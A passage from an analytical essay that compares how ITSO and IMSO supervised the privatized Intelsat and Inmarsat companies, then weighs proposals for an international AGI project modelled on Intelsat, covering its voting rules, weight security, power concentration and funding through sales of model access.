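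Unlike IMSO, ITSO had no special share. At some point the company dropped a bye-law about ITSO and the public duties, a change ITSO could have blocked with such a share. ITSO asked the FCC to make restoring the bye-law a condition of approving a merger. According to ITSO (2006), the company then promised ITSO's members that it would restore it.

Intelsat had set aside money to run ITSO for its first twelve years. After that, the company had to pay an annual sum of up to $1.8 million in 2013 dollars, which its chief executive and ITSO's Director General would negotiate "in good faith". This could be far more than IMSO's £300,000, but the amount depended on the agreement of the company that ITSO supervised.

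The same person signed the agreement for both sides, as Intelsat's Director General and as the company's future chief executive. The members had approved the text, so that person did not set the terms alone, but this was still a poor way to conclude a contract meant to let one side supervise the other.

| | IMSO and the Inmarsat company, 1999 | ITSO and the Intelsat company, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Distress service for ships | Global coverage, lifeline contracts and fair access |
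| Strongest legal remedy | Injunction | Arbitrator's order, with discretion for the company |
| Veto over founding documents | Yes, through the special share | No |
| Supervisor's income | Fixed sum, adjusted for inflation | Reserve for twelve years, then a negotiated sum |
| Outside authority | IMO, which recognizes distress services | US and UK regulators, which license orbital positions |

### Debt and new owners

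The private investors who bought the Intelsat company in January 2005 took $504.7 million in dividends and $71.5 million in fees that year, according to company filings that ITSO cited. In 2006 the company bought PanAmSat, its old rival, which raised its debt to $11.4 billion, or eight times its yearly EBITDA. ITSO expected debt payments of about $1 billion a year, or 53 percent of the two companies' combined revenue in 2005.

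ITSO worried that bankruptcy could free the company from its public duties. A bankrupt company in the United States can often abandon contracts it no longer wants to perform, leaving the other side with an unsecured claim for money, which would be little use to a country that needed a telephone link. The FCC considered this risk "largely speculative" and approved the PanAmSat purchase in June 2006.

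The Intelsat company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2020, fourteen years after ITSO had warned of the danger. But the public services agreement survived, and the company kept operating.

In April 2024 SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, agreed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion in cash. The deal valued the business, including its debt, at $5.0 billion, less than half of what Intelsat had owed in 2006. SES completed the purchase on 17 July 2025, according to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The FCC confirmed that the sale left the public duties unchanged and that they now bound SES.

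Viasat, an American satellite company, bought the Inmarsat company in 2023. Under IMSO's *Public Services Agreement* (2025), which replaced the 1999 contract, a merger or acquisition does not require IMSO's consent. The public duties stay with the Inmarsat company whoever owns it, and the company still needs IMSO's written consent to change certain articles in its founding documents.

### When ITSO's money ran out

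Lyall had feared that commercial interests would persuade governments to close ITSO when its first twelve years ended. Its members decided in 2012 to keep it. The company agreed to fund it from 2013 to 2019, but then refused to pay.

After talks over funding for 2020 and 2021 failed, ITSO began arbitration to get both the money and the information it needed to check the company's performance. The bankruptcy filing suspended the case, and ITSO survived on short-term settlements. In 2024 ITSO complained to the FCC that the company had not given it enough money, although it thought the sale to SES would help preserve the public duties (Communications Daily, *SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions*, 2024).

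This was the most serious test of ITSO's powers, and it went badly. ITSO's strongest remedy was for withheld information, but in 2025 the company was still providing too little for ITSO to assess its compliance. Service may not have failed, but ITSO could not check whether it had. This account is ITSO's own, and the company may have thought the budget or the requests for information were excessive.

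Relations improved under SES. ITSO and SES signed a funding agreement that lasts until the end of fiscal year 2028, and at the end of 2025 they were still working out what SES would have to report. ITSO got this agreement because the new owner was willing to cooperate, so ITSO could face the same problem again when the agreement expires.

### Who owns an orbital position?

Before privatization, Intelsat had acquired orbital positions and the right to use certain radio frequencies from them. ITSO calls these the Parties' *Common Heritage*. The satellites went to the company, but the treaty preserved the member states' interest in the positions. The members chose the United States and Britain to hold the ITU registrations and license the company to use the positions. The American delegate accepted the role as a "trustee" for the other members.

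ITSO bases the members' claim on the priority they gave Intelsat's system over their own national and regional satellites, which helped Intelsat obtain positions that would be hard to replace. If Intelsat stopped using a position, ITSO wanted to keep it for another operator that would accept the public duties. The FCC's original licensing order instead provided that if Intelsat or its successors stopped using a position, the registration "shall be cancelled" under ITU procedures.

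In July 2006 ITSO petitioned the FCC to add three conditions to the company's licenses:

1. The licenses would depend on the public duties in the treaty.
2. Any successor to the company, or other operator using the positions, would have to sign a public services agreement.
3. The company would pledge satellites or provide another financial guarantee, so that ITSO could maintain a basic global service if the company ran out of money.

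ITSO estimated that basic coverage needed at least five satellites, less than a tenth of the company's fleet of 53. It wanted liens on enough satellites to let it take control of five and finance their replacements. The liens would have given ITSO a claim to those satellites ahead of unsecured lenders. ITSO argued that this would cost the company nothing at first, but lenders might well have charged more if they could no longer count on those satellites for repayment.

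In February 2008 the FCC agreed that, for licensing purposes, no one could be treated as Intelsat's successor without taking on the public services agreement. ITSO's 2018 report records no liens. The successor condition proved useful when SES bought Intelsat.

ITSO's members also tried to protect the positions by amending Article XII of the treaty. If the company gives up a position, uses it contrary to the treaty or goes bankrupt, the amendment allows the United States and Britain to license that position only to an operator with a public services agreement. The Assembly approved the amendment in March 2007, but it took effect only on 16 January 2017 because two-thirds of the member states had to ratify it.

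By then ITSO had lost at least two positions. In June 2015 it told its members that it had unexpectedly lost the frequency rights at 178 degrees east. On 12 January 2017, four days before the amendment took effect, the United States asked for the rights at 177 degrees east to be cancelled. ITSO does not allege that the United States timed the request to come before the amendment.

Both positions were in the range the 2001 agreement set for the Pacific, 174 to 180 degrees east. The company could still meet its coverage duty with a satellite elsewhere in that range, but the losses left fewer places to put one. At another position, 157 degrees east, it had sought temporary arrangements with other operators to keep the registration from lapsing.

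The amendment controls who may use a position, but it can't force anyone to launch a satellite there. It also didn't require the company to give up its positions in bankruptcy, because the company already had a public services agreement. In 2018 ITSO's Director General proposed stronger terms for any other operator that took over a position, including a power to remove the operator that ITSO has never had over the Intelsat company. If talks over a dispute failed, ITSO could end the agreement, and the operator would have to leave the position within sixty days unless it went to arbitration.

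The members were still worried in 2022, when they set up a working group on the positions. ITSO had 149 member states at the end of 2025. IMSO reported on 30 September that it had attended ITSO's 42nd Assembly in 2026.

### When Inmarsat got competitors in distress service

The Inmarsat company was at first the only satellite provider in the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, the IMO's arrangement for calling for help at sea. In November 1999 the IMO adopted criteria under which other operators could also qualify. Lyall saw this as a problem for the company, because a new provider could take some of its maritime revenue without having to serve remote areas.

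In 2002 Denmark proposed that IMSO supervise any provider willing to accept its authority. Draft amendments would have required all providers to avoid discrimination, operate peacefully and compete fairly, while IMSO would have helped them serve remote areas. Some governments thought this would add useless bureaucracy, and others wanted to wait until a second provider existed. According to IMSO (2024), the Assembly adopted amendments in 2008 that extended IMSO's oversight.

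The Inmarsat company's duties shrank at about the same time. In October 2008 IMSO told the company that their agreement needed changing. A letter signed by both sides in September 2014 removed every duty except distress service, backdated to IMSO's request. This was probably because IMSO could not easily hold one company to duties that its competitors did not share. IMSO's special share and its right to an injunction did not protect the other duties, because IMSO itself had agreed to remove them.

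Iridium, which had survived bankruptcy under new owners, became the second recognized provider and signed its own agreement with IMSO, as Shippax's *Historic Public Services Agreement Signed as Iridium Continues Readying GMDSS Services* reported. The IMO has also recognized a service on BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. But according to IMSO's *2025 Financial Statements* (2026), unresolved implementation problems have kept IMSO from issuing the letter of compliance that a new provider needs before it can start. IMSO can therefore delay a new provider even after the IMO has approved it.

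IMSO now gives every new provider the same basic contract, its *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026). The Inmarsat company moved to similar terms on 9 September 2025, which brought its duties into line with Iridium's, according to IMSO's *Viasat+Inmarsat reaffirms commitment to GMDSS* (2025). The providers share the cost of supervision under a formula that IMSO's Assembly adopts, so no single company sets IMSO's budget.

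A provider must give three years' notice to change or withdraw a recognized service and five years' notice to leave the system. In both cases it also needs the IMO's endorsement. If its service falls short, IMSO takes the following steps:

1. IMSO tries to resolve the problem informally.
2. It sends a confidential warning letter with a deadline.
3. It sends a letter of non-compliance and gives the IMO a copy.
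4. It advises the IMO whether to keep, suspend or withdraw the provider's recognition.
5. The IMO makes a final decision, and the agreement ends if it withdraws recognition.

A provider that lost recognition could lose many customers, because international safety rules require ships to carry approved communications equipment. But the IMO could hardly have withdrawn recognition while the Inmarsat company was the only provider, because that would have left ships with no satellite distress service. The threat of withdrawal became more believable once there was a second provider.

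IMSO also checks the service in practice. On 5 November 2025 it watched the Inmarsat company test its backup communications, according to IMSO's *Partnership in Action for Global Maritime Safety* (2025). In separate tests, IMSO confirmed that ships could send distress alerts whatever the commercial status of their terminals, presumably even if the owner had stopped paying for ordinary service. Inmarsat Maritime (2026) analyzed 106,975 safety broadcasts sent over the system in 2025.

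These checks are better evidence than the lack of any known court case against the company. Warning letters are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often IMSO has sent one.

IMSO has also taken on work unrelated to the Inmarsat company. Since 2008 it has audited the international system for long-range ship tracking, which covers 124 governments. ITSO has no comparable additional role and depends much more on its relationship with one company.

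### Which promises lasted?

Of the public duties, distress service has the best record. It is a narrow duty that IMSO can test, and the Inmarsat company has a commercial reason to perform it, because ships that carry its equipment for safety may also buy its ordinary services. The special share and the threat of an injunction may have helped, but the company would probably have wanted to stay in the distress system without them.

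The Inmarsat company's other duties were harder to measure, and IMSO gave them up. Serving remote areas could also cost money without bringing in customers. To keep such service going, a government would have needed to pay for it or require every competitor to provide it.

The Intelsat company's duties survived a bankruptcy and a sale, probably because of the FCC more than the company's contract with ITSO. The FCC could refuse a license to a successor that did not accept the duties, while ITSO struggled to get even its own budget paid. The promise to 149 countries therefore depended heavily on one of them, the United States. Lyall had warned in 2004 that the company might have to serve American interests, and the United States later asked to cancel one of the orbital positions it was supposed to hold in trust.

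For many countries, competition may now matter more than ITSO's contract. ITSO acknowledges that other operators offer global coverage, but says none of them has promised to keep capacity available for dependent countries, as SES must. That promise would matter most to a country that other operators considered not worth serving.

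## Who proposes an Intelsat for AI, and what would it look like?

The idea of copying Intelsat comes mainly from Forethought. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote its March 2025 report on the subject, and MacAskill published a detailed design in January 2026. In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed instead letting people and governments around the world buy shares in AI companies, which he argues would be easier than creating a treaty organization.

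### Why Intelsat?

People planning a joint AI project have usually looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Forethought considers Intelsat a useful additional model because AGI, like Intelsat's satellites, would probably be used mainly for commercial purposes rather than military or scientific ones.

MacAskill and Hadshar make a limited claim. They do not argue that governments should build AGI together, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the other two. They argue that Intelsat proves such a project can work, and that both the United States and its allies can gain more from one than from the United States acting alone. They would copy four features:

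- weighted votes, with larger majorities for important decisions
- a small group of founders, which can reach agreement quickly
- a temporary first agreement that postpones the hardest disputes
- competitive contracts with private companies for the technical work

They also think a joint project could steer the technology, as Intelsat did when it chose the 24-hour orbit over AT&T's medium-altitude satellites. An AI project could fund safer uses of AI, create markets for them and ban dangerous ones. The satellite evidence for this is mixed, because Comsat settled on that orbit only after the Syncom tests, which may have mattered as much as the organization's form.

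The report concentrates on Intelsat's early years, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge. It covers everything after 1973 in a few lines and has little on profits, prices or the disputes over new investment. Its evidence comes mostly from a period when one member held a majority and no other company sold international satellite service, so it is better evidence about how to found such an organization than about how to run one for decades.

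### How AI differs from satellites

The first of four differences that MacAskill and Hadshar discuss is the size of the benefits. They put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion a year and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. They expect this to make agreement easier, since even a small share would be valuable. But larger benefits also give the leading country more reason to keep them for itself.

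AGI would also have greater military importance. Intelsat had trouble getting technical information from military satellite programs because of US arms-export rules. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or giving only the founders full access to the technology. Either choice would make the project less attractive to other allies. Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data, which was one of the main reasons the Europeans joined.

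Governments have also had a smaller role in AI than they had in satellites. They paid for much of the early satellite research, and the US government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite, so a private company could not reach orbit without its help. AI companies already own nearly all the chips they need, so governments have less to contribute.

Finally, the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories cannot currently replace, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Allies could therefore demand better terms than the Europeans got in 1964, although MacAskill and Hadshar warn that this might make the talks take longer.

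### The 2026 design

MacAskill's design would give other countries real influence over a few major decisions and let the United States make the rest. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the core of the plan, because it makes American agreement more likely and keeps the project from getting stuck in bureaucracy.

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants China to consider joining too. The founders would divide about two-thirds of the equity, and the project would sell or give away the rest.

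| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Not specified |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill hopes this would put the project so far ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments.

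Members would also agree to limit AI training outside the project. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Inspectors would check that the model could not automate much of AI research. The project could change the threshold as training methods improved. Intelsat's permanent treaty was much less strict, since it let Intelsat make only recommendations about rival systems.

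A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Outside countries that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

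The project would divide half of the 10 percent equally among countries in good standing and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, a country with 1 percent of their combined population would own about 0.08 percent of the project. That is slightly more than the minimum share in Intelsat, and the country would not have to pay for it.

### How the voting rule compares with 1964

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone under both systems, and other members could never outvote it. The main differences concern major decisions.

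| | Intelsat, 1964 | MacAskill's design, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes at the start | 61% | At least 52% |
| Major decisions | US votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some decisions after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Budgets and charges | Major | Not on the list of major decisions |
| Renegotiation | Conference planned for 1969, with no expiry date | Within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner |

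The major decisions in the 2026 design include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the goals and values it trains into its models, and deciding when to release them. Budgets and prices are not on the list, so the United States could apparently set both by itself, which it could not do in 1964.

The effect of requiring two-thirds of the votes depends on whether the project counts all the equity or only the shares that carry votes. If it counts all the equity, the United States and the other founders together have 67 percent, barely enough to pass a major decision, so almost any founder could block one until other countries bought in. If it counts only voting shares, and only founders have them, the United States starts with 52 of the 67 percentage points, or about 78 percent of the votes. It could then pass major decisions alone until other countries had bought about 11 percent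 of the equity.

The second requirement prevents that, because two-thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would always need five allies. In 1964 it could pass some major decisions with just Canada, Australia and Japan after sixty days. But the draft treaty attached to MacAskill's design omits the requirement for founders' agreement and includes only the one for two-thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but whether the allies had much power would depend on the omitted requirement.

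Renegotiation could also be harder than it was for Intelsat, whose founders expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to promise new terms if its AI lead is growing. The 2026 deadline could fall up to five years after AGI arrives, when the country with a majority of the votes might need its partners least.

### The author's doubts

MacAskill only tentatively favors an international project. Forethought's published design lists the main worries as the unusual form of government, slow or poor decisions, and the concentration of power. Well-regulated private companies might do better on all three.

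In a footnote to a forum copy of the design, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill says he has grown more hesitant since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI systems improving their own software would accelerate progress only modestly, and that companies will make AI follow human intentions because customers demand it. Both changes weaken the case for putting governments in charge.

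Forethought does not plan to continue this line of research. It published the design partly so that a worked-out version would exist if some event suddenly made governments interested.

### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom calls the alternative *open global investment*. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and investors from almost anywhere, including governments that compete with the United States, could buy their shares. In one example, no country could own more than 20 percent of a company. A government could reserve the shares with the most votes for citizens of countries that accepted rules on responsible AI.

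Bostrom argues that this is more practical than a treaty organization because company law and stock markets already exist, while a treaty could take years to negotiate. Investors would supply the money, so governments would not have to. AI companies would also prefer it to a project that took over their work or reduced them to contractors. When Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, Alphabet and Meta already had public shareholders, and foreign funds could probably negotiate to buy shares in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

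Bostrom also thinks property rights may protect foreigners better than a treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. During the Second World War, American and British leaders agreed to keep cooperating on atomic energy afterward, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together.

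That example only partly supports Bostrom's model, because a shareholder can claim compensation for a seized investment but not access to the technology. If the United States stopped an AI company from selling its best models abroad, a British shareholder might still collect dividends, but British businesses would not have access to the models. Bostrom accepts that the United States might impose such restrictions, and that rival countries might therefore keep building their own AI.

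Bostrom argues that share ownership would also be fairer than a project run by the United States alone. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership has a Gini index of about 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A purely American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because it would exclude almost 96 percent of humanity. The comparison does not include MacAskill's design, which would give equity to countries that could not afford to buy any.

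Bostrom concedes two advantages to an Intelsat for AI. Many countries might see a partnership of governments as more legitimate than a foreign company. Their share of the profits might also escape US tax, as most Signatories' earnings from Intelsat did.

Critics object that open investment would reward the founders and early backers of AI companies for taking risks with everyone's safety. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, but thinks it would be wrong to confiscate money made under the existing rules.

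The satellite record offers some support for both approaches. European governments insisted on a treaty organization in the 1960s but had accepted a company by 2001. The Inmarsat company combined the two, with private owners and a treaty body that could veto changes to its public duties. This arrangement could address some of the worries about a purely private company, but Inmarsat seems to have received much less attention than Intelsat as a model for AI.

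### Could many members keep the technology secure?

A stolen AI model would be easier to use than a stolen satellite design, which was no use without a factory and a rocket. A model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a computer file, so a thief with enough chips could run the model almost immediately. Every government with access adds people and computers that an attacker could target. Bostrom makes this objection to an AI version of CERN, which might employ people from around the world, some of them under diplomatic protection.

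MacAskill responds that the project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, so that each holds only a piece. Under a method called secret sharing, any six of nine founders could combine their pieces to unlock the file, while five could learn nothing from theirs. This would protect a stored copy from thieves, and from the United States if it tried to take the model for itself.

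It would do less to protect a model in use. Ordinary chips have to decrypt a model's weights before they can run it, and a project that sold model access would run its models all day. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. The founders would therefore also need to control the machines, which is why MacAskill proposes kill switches in every data center. If each founder could use them alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project. Bostrom suggests a similar system for private data centers, but would require several countries to act together.

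MacAskill also argues that member countries would have less reason to steal the technology or build their own, because they would share the benefits. This is plausible for allies but less convincing for China, which would have to give up independent frontier development in exchange for a minority stake.

### Would it concentrate too much power?

The ban on outside training would leave a single organization in control of the most advanced AI. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that, in the extreme case, AI progress could become so fast that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. They think this is a reason to prefer a coalition of democracies to a company or a single country.

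They illustrate the point with a calculation. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democracy wants to rule as an autocrat. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20 percent. If four leaders would have to conspire, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent.

The second figure is too optimistic for MacAskill's design. It assumes that the leaders' intentions are unrelated, but similar political movements often gain power in several countries at once. One reader of the note warned that voters with the same ideology might cooperate across borders, so several governments could fail together. The calculation also applies only to decisions that need four governments. The United States would make ordinary decisions alone, and an American leader who wanted to take over the project might begin by classifying important questions as ordinary.

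Another reader doubted that elected governments could be trusted with a technology that let them seize so much power so quickly, and preferred training AI on many small computers with different owners. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company would be worse, since its chief executive or largest shareholders could end up in control and voters could not remove them. Bostrom proposes keeping the company and the government separate so that each can restrain the other. That separation could be hard to maintain if the government depended on the company for its defense.

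### Would the United States join?

The United States would have to share control of a technology in which it already leads. MacAskill thinks allies could persuade it to do so with both benefits and threats. They could share the cost, contribute researchers and promise the project first claim on advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project.

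MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today. They would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that whoever built it first could dominate the rest. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in that situation, but that American leaders are more likely to see AI as an important but ordinary technology. Even if they did believe AGI was close, the United States might refuse to let foreign governments switch off its data centers. The forum copy of the design suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

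Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but the United States cooperated partly to compete with the Soviet Union and partly because it needed foreign telephone networks. An American AI company can already sell to customers in most countries over the internet, so the second reason is much weaker for AI.

The United States may also be able to get some of the benefits without sharing control. In June 2026, Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security, expanded to 24 countries, and 35 countries endorsed a joint statement on AI, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. If allies will help secure the chip supply through such a coalition, the United States has less reason to offer them votes on how to develop AI.

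### Joint projects in 2026

Government interest in joint AI projects grew in 2026, mostly outside the United States. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. It will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidential announcement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

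The laboratory planned by EU countries and private partners will work on frontier AI models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and the laboratory will be non-profit (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). Intelsat's owners, by contrast, invested partly to earn a return.

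In September, 19 EU countries also began a joint program worth more than €10 billion to support industrial AI (Krempl 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). This is a much larger sum, but its purpose is to build up European industry.

Researchers have encouraged such cooperation among "middle powers", countries with substantial resources that trail the United States and China in AI. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match either country on its own, but together they can keep some technological independence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help organize them. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how these countries can make AI safer.

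The European laboratory could eventually strengthen its members' position in talks with Washington. MacAskill's list of possible threats includes an "Airbus for AGI", named after the company European countries created to compete with Boeing, partly to avoid an American monopoly on airliners. Germany and the Netherlands belong to the laboratory and are also on MacAskill's list of founders. But the laboratory's initial funding is tiny compared with the $1 trillion that MacAskill expects a single leading training run to cost by the end of the decade. With a laboratory this size, the threat would probably be little more believable than Europe's idea of a rival satellite system was in the 1960s.

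## Could a joint AI project fund itself by selling model access?

Selling access to AI models can cover the cost of running them, but it is less clear whether it can also pay for developing new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That was the only profitable quarter of those the company disclosed. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

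A joint project might fund itself from sales once it had a leading model and many customers. But it would first need far more capital than Intelsat did, and it could lose customers much faster. No group of governments has run a business selling model access, so these are inferences from the satellite record and from AI companies' accounts.

### Raising the capital

Forethought estimates that Comsat's $200 million share offering would be worth about $2 billion today. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, about forty times as much, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, 2026). Anthropic had already raised $141.1 billion by the end of June. OpenAI raised $122 billion in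 March, according to the Chinese financial news report *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元* (金融界, 2026).

Anthropic spends far more on developing future models than on serving its current customers. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Research computing took about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, and serving customers took about 15. Intelsat also had to pay for satellites before they earned anything, but Comsat expected each one to last 10 to 13 years. Anthropic, by contrast, has already released two successors to Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026.

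By November 2026, Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The satellite organizations' largest commitments were much smaller relative to their revenue.

| Commitment | Amount | Multiple of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's contracts at the end of 1993 | $1.7 billion | 2.4 |
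| Inmarsat's planned satellite phone system | $3 billion | 8 |
| Anthropic's purchases and leases, November 2026 | $900.9 billion | 11 |

Intelsat's members kept paying at the first of these levels, while some of Inmarsat's refused to pay at the second. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in that its revenue is growing far faster than Inmarsat's did. But $451.6 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's October sales were $81 billion at an annual rate, so even a very successful seller of model access is relying on future growth.

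MacAskill's design for a joint project would call for similar sums from governments. He foresees a $1 trillion training run. If the owners that pay for their equity split that cost in proportion to their stakes, the United States would owe about $578 billion, the other eight founders $167 billion in total (an average of $21 billion each), and later investors $256 billion.

Under Forethought's published design, the project would sell investors their 23 percent of the equity in stages, to pay for successive training runs. Once those shares were sold, the project would have to use its profits, call on its members for money or issue new shares. New shares could end the American majority. If a project with $1 trillion of capital raised another $500 billion by issuing shares and the United States bought none, the US stake would fall from 52 to about 35 percent.

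Members would therefore have to vote for large payments repeatedly, including during elections and budget crises. Some would probably refuse, especially after a model that sold badly. The project could let members opt out of funding each new model, as Inmarsat's members could with ICO. But successive models share research, data and staff, so members that had paid for the last model would want a share of the income from the next, even if they had opted out of it.

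Governments could contribute things other than cash. The draft treaty allows contributions of services and products, and MacAskill suggests that governments could order chips years in advance, commission power plants and waive building restrictions. These may be easier for a legislature to approve than a payment of $20 billion. But members would have to agree on how many shares a power plant or a building permit was worth, a problem Intelsat avoided by requiring cash.

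Liability could also deter members, as it did at Inmarsat. An AI system that helped someone carry out an attack could lead to much larger claims than a failed satellite. A joint AI project would probably need to place its commercial business in a company under national law from the start.

### Shares based on use

Intelsat set each member's share of the capital according to its share of use. In a joint AI project, that rule would have the United States supply most of the capital. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's filing. If a joint project's sales were divided the same way, and half of its sales outside the United States went to non-members, the United States would account for 80 percent of the members' use. It would have to supply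 80 percent of the capital and would expect the same share of the votes.

In an invented example of the rule, a project has $300 billion of capital in chips and models. Each year it spends $55 billion on operations, writes off $100 billion because its equipment and models last only three years, and aims for a 15 percent return, or $45 billion. To cover all three, it charges its customers $200 billion a year. As at Intelsat, the $145 billion collected for the write-off and the return goes back to members in proportion to their capital. Member A starts with 80 percent of the use and Member B with 20 percent. Payments are in billions of dollars.

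| Case | Buyer | Share of use | Share of capital | Pays | Gets back | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use matches capital | A | 80% | 80% | 160 | 116 | 44 |
| | B | 20% | 20% | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| B's use doubles | A | 60% | 80% | 120 | 116 | 4 |
| | B | 40% | 20% | 80 | 29 | 51 |
| Non-members buy heavily | A | 48% | 80% | 96 | 116 | −20 |
| | B | 12% | 20% | 24 | 29 | −5 |
| | Non-members | 40% | 0% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

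When B's share of use doubles, its net payment rises from $11 billion to $51 billion. Of the $51 billion, $22 billion is B's part of the operating cost and $29 billion pays for its use of A's capital. At the next reset, B also has to buy another 20 percent of the project from A for $60 billion.

The gap is expensive because AI equipment loses value quickly. If the same $300 billion of equipment lasted ten years, as a satellite might, B would pay A $15 billion instead of $29 billion. Shares of use could also change faster than they did for telephone calls. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost fifteen times what it had been a year earlier. The project could reset shares every quarter, but its members would then be trading stakes worth tens of billions of dollars each time.

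Heavy use by non-members creates a different problem by giving members a strong reason to raise prices. In the example, non-members pay $80 billion for service that costs $22 billion to provide, and members receive $25 billion more than they pay in charges. This surplus is not profit, because members have to put $100 billion back each year to replace old chips and models. If they doubled the target return to 30 percent, non-members would pay another $18 billion. At Intelsat, by contrast, a higher return mainly raised both the charges members paid and the payments they received.

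That would make it harder to keep MacAskill's promise of cheap access for non-member countries. In the example, their tenth of the equity would earn them $4.5 billion of the $45 billion return, but they would still pay far more than they received.

Members might also argue about where use took place. A German factory might use software from an American company that runs on the project's computers in Japan. Inmarsat split the credit for each call between the ship's country and the country on land, but a call had two clear ends. Customers could easily move the billing address for an AI service. A government that wanted to avoid a large capital payment would want use counted elsewhere, and one that wanted more votes would try to attract it.

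Intelsat's formula therefore looks like a poor fit for AI. A project could instead fix each member's stake or let members trade shares freely, and charge everyone for what they used. But it would then need another way to restrain prices, such as a regulator or real competition.

### Who would sell the service?

Intelsat sold through its members because they controlled the telephone networks. An AI project could reach most customers over the internet, but resellers might still help it grow. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell software to their computing customers through online stores called cloud marketplaces. These marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)).

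In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they collected for Anthropic, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article based on Reuters' reporting. That is a markup of 19 percent on what Anthropic received. In 1997, Comsat's markups on Intelsat's prices ranged from 26 to 270 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic sets its own prices, also sells directly and can choose among several marketplaces, while American customers had to buy from Comsat for most of Intelsat's history.

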